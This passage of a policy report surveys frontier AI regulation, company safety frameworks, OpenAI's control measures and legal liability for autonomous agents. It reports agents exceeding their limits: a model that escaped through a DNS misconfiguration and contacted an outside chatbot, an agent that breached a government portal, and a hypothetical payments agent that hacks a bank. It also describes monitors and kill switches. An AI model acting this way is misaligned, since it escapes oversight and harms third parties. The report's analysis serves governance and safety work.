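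British safety regulators also expect firms to keep reducing a risk that lies between "broadly acceptable" and "intolerable" until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The surveyed experts supported this approach for AI (0.90). It avoids treating a model just below a line as perfectly safe, and it allows for what people would lose from further restrictions. A model that could help someone build a virus may also help others develop a vaccine. But someone has to judge when the cost becomes disproportionate, and a developer will tend to decide this sooner than the people at risk would.

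Limiting the risk from each developer doesn't limit the total risk to society. If twenty developers each release a model that adds 0.0001 expected pandemics a year, and these risks are separate, together they add 0.002, as much as the one unprotected model in the example. A government would need to set a limit on total risk and divide it among the developers it supervises. Even then, its citizens would be exposed to pandemics made possible by models from countries that tolerate more risk.

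## What must a developer do when a threshold is reached?

In most places, what a developer must do when a threshold is reached depends largely on what it has promised. The main exception is the European Union, which attaches legal duties to its compute threshold and since August 2026 has been able to fine developers who neglect them.

### One model's path through the EU rules

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU threshold, and sell it in Europe. Under the AI Act, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can learn this from its own training plans, so the notice may be due before training starts.

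Like every developer of a general-purpose model, the company must write technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for models that pose systemic risk. The company must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the risks. It must report serious incidents and protect both the model and the machines that hold it. It has these duties even if it publishes the model's weights.

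The Act covers these duties in a few sentences, and the Code of Practice gives the details. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

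If the company signs, it must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. It has to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and compares the results with risk levels it set beforehand. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company can't find anyone qualified. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it decides to release the model, it must send the AI Office a report explaining why.

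The AI Office does not have to approve that report before sales begin. A drug company, by contrast, can't sell a medicine in Europe until a regulator has authorised it.

After release, the code sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
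| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI had recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August. A five-day deadline would have required a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But reports under the code go to the AI Office and national authorities, so the organisation whose systems the agent entered might still not be told.

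### What the AI Office can do about it

The AI Office prefers to begin with what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff question a developer and suggest improvements. It had only this informal method during the first year of the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it can also:

- demand information and documents
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it
- order the developer to reduce a risk
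- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it
- fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The 3% limit is higher than the €15 million limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, but losing access to the European market could easily cost it more.

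The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A company may therefore be selling two similar models when the AI Office can act on only one of them.

The AI Office used its new powers within the month, although sources disagree about the day. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers under the Act, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirming that the Commission had sent requests that week. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents,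 l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

More than 30 companies received requests, some of them Chinese, but the Commission has not named them. Most of the questions were about copyright and training data, and went to developers that had not published the required summary or had ignored informal enquiries. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety:

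- How do they stop people, or an AI system, from stealing the model?
- How much access do they give outside evaluators?
- What do they do with safety recommendations from outsiders?
- How do they monitor the model's use after release?

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. Whether a company received the questions therefore doesn't show whether it has broken the law. On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The Commission had not announced any breach.

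The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but failing to answer one can itself lead to a penalty of up to 3% of turnover, according to the Mondaq note. Euractiv describes a second request before any fine. The AI Office also accepts whistleblower reports and complaints from companies that build on a model. These may be more useful than questionnaires, since a developer can answer every question truthfully without mentioning a problem that nobody asked about.

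### Rules in the United States, China and South Korea

California's law and the federal measures differ greatly in what they ask of developers, although they apply to many of the same companies.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office receives reports and the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
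| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Close to California's, after amendments | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In rules that officials have kept private | Federal testing of advanced models | Federal agencies | None of its own |
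| White House Accord, September 2026 | Training and deploying "frontier models", which it does not define | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor the company hires, and its board | None |
| China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | A public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and registration of the algorithm; control of illegal content | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
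| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | At least 10²⁶ training operations, with further criteria | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; report the results | The Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

California's fines are small for large developers. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine about every 26 minutes. The law probably influences large developers more through publicity, because it requires them to tell the public what they will do and makes it illegal not to do it. It also covers some of the danger before release, because large developers must give summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

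South Korea's maximum fine is so low that a large developer would comply mainly to stay on good terms with the ministry. China's rules are stricter because a regulator can keep a chatbot off the market. But they grew out of controls on online content, so a model that is very good at hacking could pass the assessment if it gives no forbidden political answers. A Chinese developer that sells a large model in Europe also has to deal with the AI Office.

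The federal position is harder to describe. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" to the day before OpenAI published its proposals on 2 June. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs a statute to fine a company. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. They have good reason to be, since a company can't plan for a threshold it hasn't seen. The public also can't tell whether anyone has crossed it.

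Federal law could still displace (pre-empt) the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump responded that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but his order can't repeal them. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft federal law. OpenAI proposed that Congress turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, an approach it called "reverse federalism". No pre-emption statute appears to have passed by December 2026, so California's law still applies and New York's is due to take effect in January.

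### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which describes four layers of control:

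1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies have since accepted deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

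The Accord covers training as well as release, which much of the EU's system does not, but nobody can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message as "police yourselves", and Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements for CFIUS, the American committee that vets foreign investment, objects that the companies "believe" each of them "should" put the four layers in place, and that neither word can be shown to be false. CFIUS agreements, by contrast, have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

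The criticism is slightly too harsh on the language, because the text also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the criticism is right about the incentives. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government neither appoints the auditors nor sets a test method. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a strict auditor can lose work to a more lenient one. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work to common accounting rules and can lose their licence.

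### How company frameworks work

The Accord adds little to what the leading developers had already promised in their own frameworks. Those frameworks mostly set out what the company will do when a model reaches a capability threshold. METR found that all twelve companies it studied describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe protection against theft of the weights. Nine state conditions for holding back a release, and only eight for halting development.

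Some frameworks set different requirements at different levels. OpenAI's framework requires robust safeguards before the company releases a model rated "High". For a model rated "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company never intends to release the model. The development requirement is one of the few rules anywhere that would apply to an accident in a laboratory.

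A company can change its own promises, and several have weakened or strengthened theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and overall risk did not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework later that year.

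Anthropic made the biggest retreat. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone, arguing in effect that one careful company's pause would achieve little if others carried on. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review. METR has been criticising these reports. The public now knows more about Anthropic's reasoning but has less assurance that the company will pause training.

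California's law limits this freedom a little. A large developer may rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days and follow whatever version is in force. The developer still interprets the rules it writes, so vague wording works in its favour. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for hacking, without safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

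### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's Astra model is the best test so far of whether a company will follow its framework when doing so is expensive. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model's hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of the model's actions as an agent.

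By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the rating. A model can earn it by carrying out new kinds of attack or, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also did well on that test, using two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a single file.

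At this level, OpenAI's safeguards had to guard against both criminal use of Astra and harmful actions by the model itself. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests worded to evade refusal, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, including software that screens conversations, and it initially restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

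The company stopped or delayed work several times during these months:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face attack | Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Case by case, under tighter controls |
| Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by scoring a model's attempts) on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
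| Announced on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 1 October |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a change in how staff must respond to alarms. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the default had been to continue the hacking test unless staff had a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

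These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, 23 days after the large training run restarted, a research model exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model used this route to contact an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI's own monitor caught the model, and the company stopped its most advanced training for 11 days.

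OpenAI has since built a central switch called Control Room. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output, so staff or an automatic monitor can stop a job by blocking permission. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. The models also stop if Control Room fails, which is sensible for research, where an interruption mostly costs money.

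Astra shows that a framework can change what a company does. OpenAI delayed an important product partly because of its rules on development. But the pauses also followed an embarrassing attack that had already attracted the FBI's attention, so it is hard to say how much the framework would have achieved alone. OpenAI also had no evident duty to tell the federal government, and a White House official told Axios that it had done so "voluntarily".

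### What a safety case contains

Since September, OpenAI has wanted something more demanding than a list of safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power, railways and offshore oil in Britain have long required them. The payments agent from earlier in this report could have a short one:

| Part | Content |
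|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not pay a new bank account unless a person has approved it |
| Argument | Money can leave only through the bank's interface, which rejects any account that is not on a list. Only the finance manager can add to the list, and the agent does not have her login |
| Evidence | The interface's settings, a log of every change to the list, and 3,000 failed attempts by testers to make the agent pay an unlisted account |

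When the reasoning is laid out like this, a critic can see where to challenge it. The testers may have tried to persuade the agent without looking for flaws in the interface. The claim may also be too narrow. If the manager approved a fraudster's account on the agent's advice, the money would be lost even though every statement in the safety case was true.

A frontier training run needs a much longer argument. Suppose a developer claims that a model in training won't cause serious harm outside the company, and cites two safeguards: a sealed environment that fails in one run in 100 and a monitor that misses one escape in 20. If the failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run in 2,000. But a model that can break out of the environment may also be able to disable the monitor, and then the figure could be close to one in 100. The developer therefore has to give evidence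 that the failures are independent, as well as evidence for each safeguard.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the company thinks safety cases should cover. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, and attack their own test environments with partly trained versions of the model. They would track how often models recognise a test, and set a level at which work must stop. They would also keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter, which would have helped investigators of the Hugging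 Face attack, who had incomplete logs. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has since extended the approach to internal use and release.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An independent adviser also failed to catch the errors. AI developers are under more commercial pressure than those engineers were and have far less experience.

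### Should companies mark their own work?

The argument for leaving much of this to companies is that they can act faster than regulators and know more about their models. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of forming it and changed its security rules within weeks, while the European Commission has not updated its compute threshold since negotiators agreed on it in 2023. A detailed law written before July 2026 might have made OpenAI spend time on the wrong safeguards. Company staff can also see problems in unreleased models that an inspector would not know to ask about.

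But OpenAI also decided for itself, less than four weeks after first raising the alarm, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The judgement may well have been right, but the UK AI Security Institute's later tests could not confirm it because they ran with the safeguards off. Nobody outside the company had to agree before release, even if OpenAI's standard was too low.

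Competition makes this worse. OpenAI says its pause put it at a disadvantage, and that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said this was unrelated to any security incident. A company that can't see what its rivals are doing will find it hard to justify a long pause to its investors. OpenAI now wants common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models pass an agreed level of ability, but it has not said who would enforce them.

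Companies could choose their own methods while someone else decides whether the result is good enough. British nuclear operators write their own safety cases, but they need the regulator's permission for the most important steps. The EU and California have each adopted part of this arrangement. The EU's AI Office can test a model itself, but developers do not need its permission to release one. California can hold developers to their published frameworks, but its attorney general has no routine access to the models and would usually have to learn of a violation from an incident, a whistleblower or the developer's own reports.

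## Who answers for harm done by an autonomous system?

A regulator's fine goes to the state, so someone harmed by an AI agent usually has to sue for compensation. When asked at a 2026 AI safety summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to the Mexican newspaper Noroeste. Under current law, the bank might have trouble making anyone pay.

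Suppose a Californian company develops a model. A British software firm, the deployer, turns it into an agent that handles payments and runs it on its own servers. A Spanish hotel company, the user, asks the agent why a transfer to a supplier in Barbados has not arrived. The bank's website doesn't answer the question, so the agent finds a security flaw, enters the bank's internal systems and reads thousands of customers' records. Its requests also take down the payment system for two days. Nobody told it to break in. Repairs and lost business cost the bank $10 million. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in much the same way while looking for statistics.

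The bank can probably sue in Barbados, where the damage happened. But the defendants keep their money elsewhere, so it would also need a court in California, Britain or Spain to enforce the judgment.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the bank must show that a defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Barbadian negligence law comes largely from English law. The most thorough recent guide to English law on this question is Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce is an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates the final version to 7 July, after a draft in January. The taskforce's statement doesn't bind judges,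 but they have adopted its earlier statements on other technologies.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for unforeseeable uses of it.

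The three firms could foresee different things. The hotel company asked a routine question and would probably escape liability unless it had ignored warnings. The deployer gave the agent its tools and should have tested how the agent responded when a website refused it. The developer knew most about how the model behaved. If its own tests had shown the model going beyond its authorised target, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5.6 Sol, it could hardly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable.

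The developer might reply that nobody could have predicted this agent exploiting this flaw in this bank. The outcome then depends on how specifically the court describes the event. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) notes that two American judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident. He wants courts to treat injury from a misaligned, faulty or misused agent as foreseeable in general when they decide whether a developer owed a duty. They would still examine the facts of each case to decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. But his proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the bank.

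The bank's bigger problem is that its loss was purely financial. English negligence law usually doesn't compensate such loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant, and American courts often apply a similar rule. The bank would have a much easier case if the agent had physically damaged its property.

The claim can also fail because the precaution that would have prevented the harm was too expensive. Some American courts use a formula from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose tighter limits on the agent would cost the deployer $2 million a year and remove a 10% yearly chance of a $10 million break-in. The expected saving is

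0.1 × $10 million = $1 million a year,

so the deployer was not careless to do without them, and the bank bears its own loss even though everyone could foresee it.

If two or more firms were careless, the bank may not be able to show that the damage would not have happened without a particular firm's carelessness. English courts can then ask whether a firm "materially contributed" to the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says the taskforce added this approach to its final statement, along with contributory negligence. If the bank had left a known flaw unrepaired for months, a court could reduce its damages but not refuse them altogether.

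### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if it supervised her properly. If a clerk at the hotel company had broken into the bank to trace the payment, the company might have had to pay damages, provided a court found the break-in closely enough connected with her job. English law doesn't extend this rule to software. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce reasons that a party can be liable in this way only for another legal person, which an AI agent isn't. A company that replaces its clerk with an agent may therefore reduce its liability for the same act.

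There is an exception for duties that an organisation can't delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI system harmed a patient, the hospital would probably be liable even if the hospital had chosen the system carefully. The hotel company owes no such duty to a foreign bank.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Its main example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries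 themselves.

These rulings concern what a company tells people through its own website or product. They are good precedents for a customer the hotel's chatbot misinforms, but weaker for a bank that never dealt with the hotel company. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes US law as unsettled and points out that an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court.

### Treating the agent as a product

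In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI built into a physical product such as a robot, but probably not software alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the point.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that go on the market after that date, as Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* notes. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that seems likely.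 The British deployer and the Californian developer could both be defendants, the developer as the maker of a component.

The directive doesn't help the bank, because only individuals can claim under it. The bank's customers could claim for injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of private data, but the agent only read their records. They may not be able to use the directive anyway, since European courts often apply the law of the country where the damage happened. In most member states, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This partly brings back the argument about foresight that the rule was meant to avoid.

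The AI Liability Directive would have suited the bank better, but the European Commission, which proposed it in 2022, withdrew it in 2025 after member states and parliament failed to agree on it. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. It would have covered any type of victim, including companies.

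American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's death. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Josh Hawley wants the same approach for agents, such as one that shuts down a bank so that people can't get their money.

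### Treating the activity as dangerous

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that American courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. A company that blasts rock near houses may already have to pay for damage on this basis, no matter how careful it was.

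On a common American test, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but asking an agent about a late payment soon won't be, so the test fits the developer better than the hotel company. The bank would still have to get around the requirement of *physical* harm. English law has a narrower rule, from an 1868 case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. It covers dangerous things that escape from someone's land, and an agent that gets out of a test environment escapes only figuratively.

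Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard prefer to compare AI systems to dogs, as Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes. They sort the systems by how dangerous they are and by whether someone can be held accountable for them. A chatbot that gives bad advice about business rules is like a Pomeranian, and a system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull. Both systems have owners who can pay. The traditional English rule on dogs fits the bank's case fairly well. An owner who knew that his dog tended to bite was liable when it did, whether or not he had been careless that day. A developer that had measured its model's tendency to break into systems would be in a similar position. No court appears to have extended the rule to software.

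### Did anyone commit a crime?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered how the Act applies to an AI agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant used customers' password-protected accounts at their direction, without telling Amazon that it was an AI agent. In March, a lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop.

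The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the court reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user was the one accessing Amazon. The product's design was decisive because only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon, while the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back.

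The payments agent, by contrast, contacts the bank from the deployer's servers, so a court might find that the deployer accessed the bank's system. But neither the deployer nor the hotel company intended a break-in, so possibly nobody committed the offence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that present law deals poorly with hacking that no human intended (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

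Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with this. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill would probably make the developer in the bank case liable if its safeguards were poor, but not a hotel company that did not know what the agent could do. The bill was still a proposal in November.

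*Amazon v. Perplexity* settles very little about compensation. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide whether a developer could be liable in negligence, or liable under the same Act if it had more control over its agent. The case is also ongoing.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers asked whether anyone *deserves* blame in such cases long before AI agents could make purchases. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about it to control what it does. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, and an operator who follows the manual can rely on that prediction. But a machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that neither of them wrote or can read. Matthias concluded that holding the maker or operator responsible would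 be unjust for a growing class of machine actions, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) makes a related legal argument about systems that advise people, such as a program that recommends a diagnosis to a doctor. The doctor may know that the program is sometimes wrong without being able to tell when. If the program is used because it finds patterns people can't see, even a careful doctor has no good way to check a particular answer. According to Reed and colleagues, Selbst thinks many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable.

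Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, examine the whole supply chain and argue that accountability makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control, which most regulation assumes is the case. In the bank case, the developer knew most about how the model tended to behave, but the deployer was better placed to stop the agent. Fraser and Suzor do not conclude that the law is inadequate, and Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, urges lawyers and campaigners to find provisions they can use in existing laws.

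### Replies to the gap

One reply is that, well before the break-in, the firms made choices for which they are responsible. Martin Hilbert, of the University of California, Davis, traces these choices through five layers, described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*: the objective the developer sets, the training, the deployment with its permissions and safeguards, the user's instructions, and the monitoring afterwards. In his view, a firm that can't predict each output can still be responsible for known kinds of failure. The Dutch data protection regulator took a similar view in the childcare benefits case.

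Abungu goes further and argues that unpredictability results partly from developers' choices. They choose designs that perform well over designs that people can understand, and they let agents act alone. He thinks it would be unfair for them to escape liability because of a property they engineered. This is persuasive about autonomy, since the deployer could have required a person to approve any new route into a bank's systems. But nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model that people fully understand, so the argument is less persuasive about opacity. A developer could avoid opacity only by not building the model, which may be right in some cases but is a much bigger demand than requiring human approval.

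Strict liability avoids the argument about foresight because it only settles who pays. A dog's owner may have done nothing wrong on the day it bites someone, but it is fairer for him to pay than for the person it bit. This answers Matthias on compensation. Many victims also want someone to blame, which strict liability doesn't give them, but it would be wrong to imprison an engineer to satisfy them.

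Unpredictability causes only some of the bank's difficulties. The rules on financial loss, the limits of product liability and the trouble of enforcing a judgment abroad would also obstruct a claim over ordinary software that was badly written. Foreseeability is also becoming easier to prove, because every publicised incident gives developers notice of what their agents may do, although the first victims of a new kind of failure still have the weakest claims.

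### Who would pay for each repair?

Most proposals would either give the victim a better defendant or make the facts easier to prove.

| Proposal | Who bears the cost | Effect on the bank's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Duties shared by contribution | All three firms, but mainly the developer and deployer | Adds a wealthy defendant, if the duties protect outsiders |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers and deployers, then their customers through prices | Ensures that a liable firm can pay |
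| Logs and agent identification | Deployers and users, who also lose some privacy | Shows whose agent it was and what it had been told to do |
| A state's power to cut off access | Developers, and local people who lose the service | None for past losses; might shorten an attack |

#### Sharing the duties

Reed and colleagues would keep the user as the main responsible party, but give developers and deployers duties based on how much each contributed to the risk, knew about it and could have done to prevent it. Contracts currently tend to shift responsibility away from developers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The bank never signed those terms, so they wouldn't stop it from suing the provider, but the provider might then try to recover the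 money from its customer.

Suppose a court assigns 50% of the $10 million to the developer, 40% to the deployer and 10% to the hotel company, and the deployer goes bankrupt. If each firm owes only its own share, the bank loses $4 million. If each is liable for the whole amount, as English law usually provides when several wrongdoers cause a single harm, the bank can collect everything from the developer, which must then try to recover the other firms' shares from them. The second rule protects victims better, but it makes the richest company in the chain pay most of the cost of other firms' mistakes.

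Since 2025 the UK Treasury has been able to designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year, take part in incident exercises and accept review by the regulators. Reed and colleagues expected the first major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. The regime protects financial stability but doesn't compensate anyone for harm.

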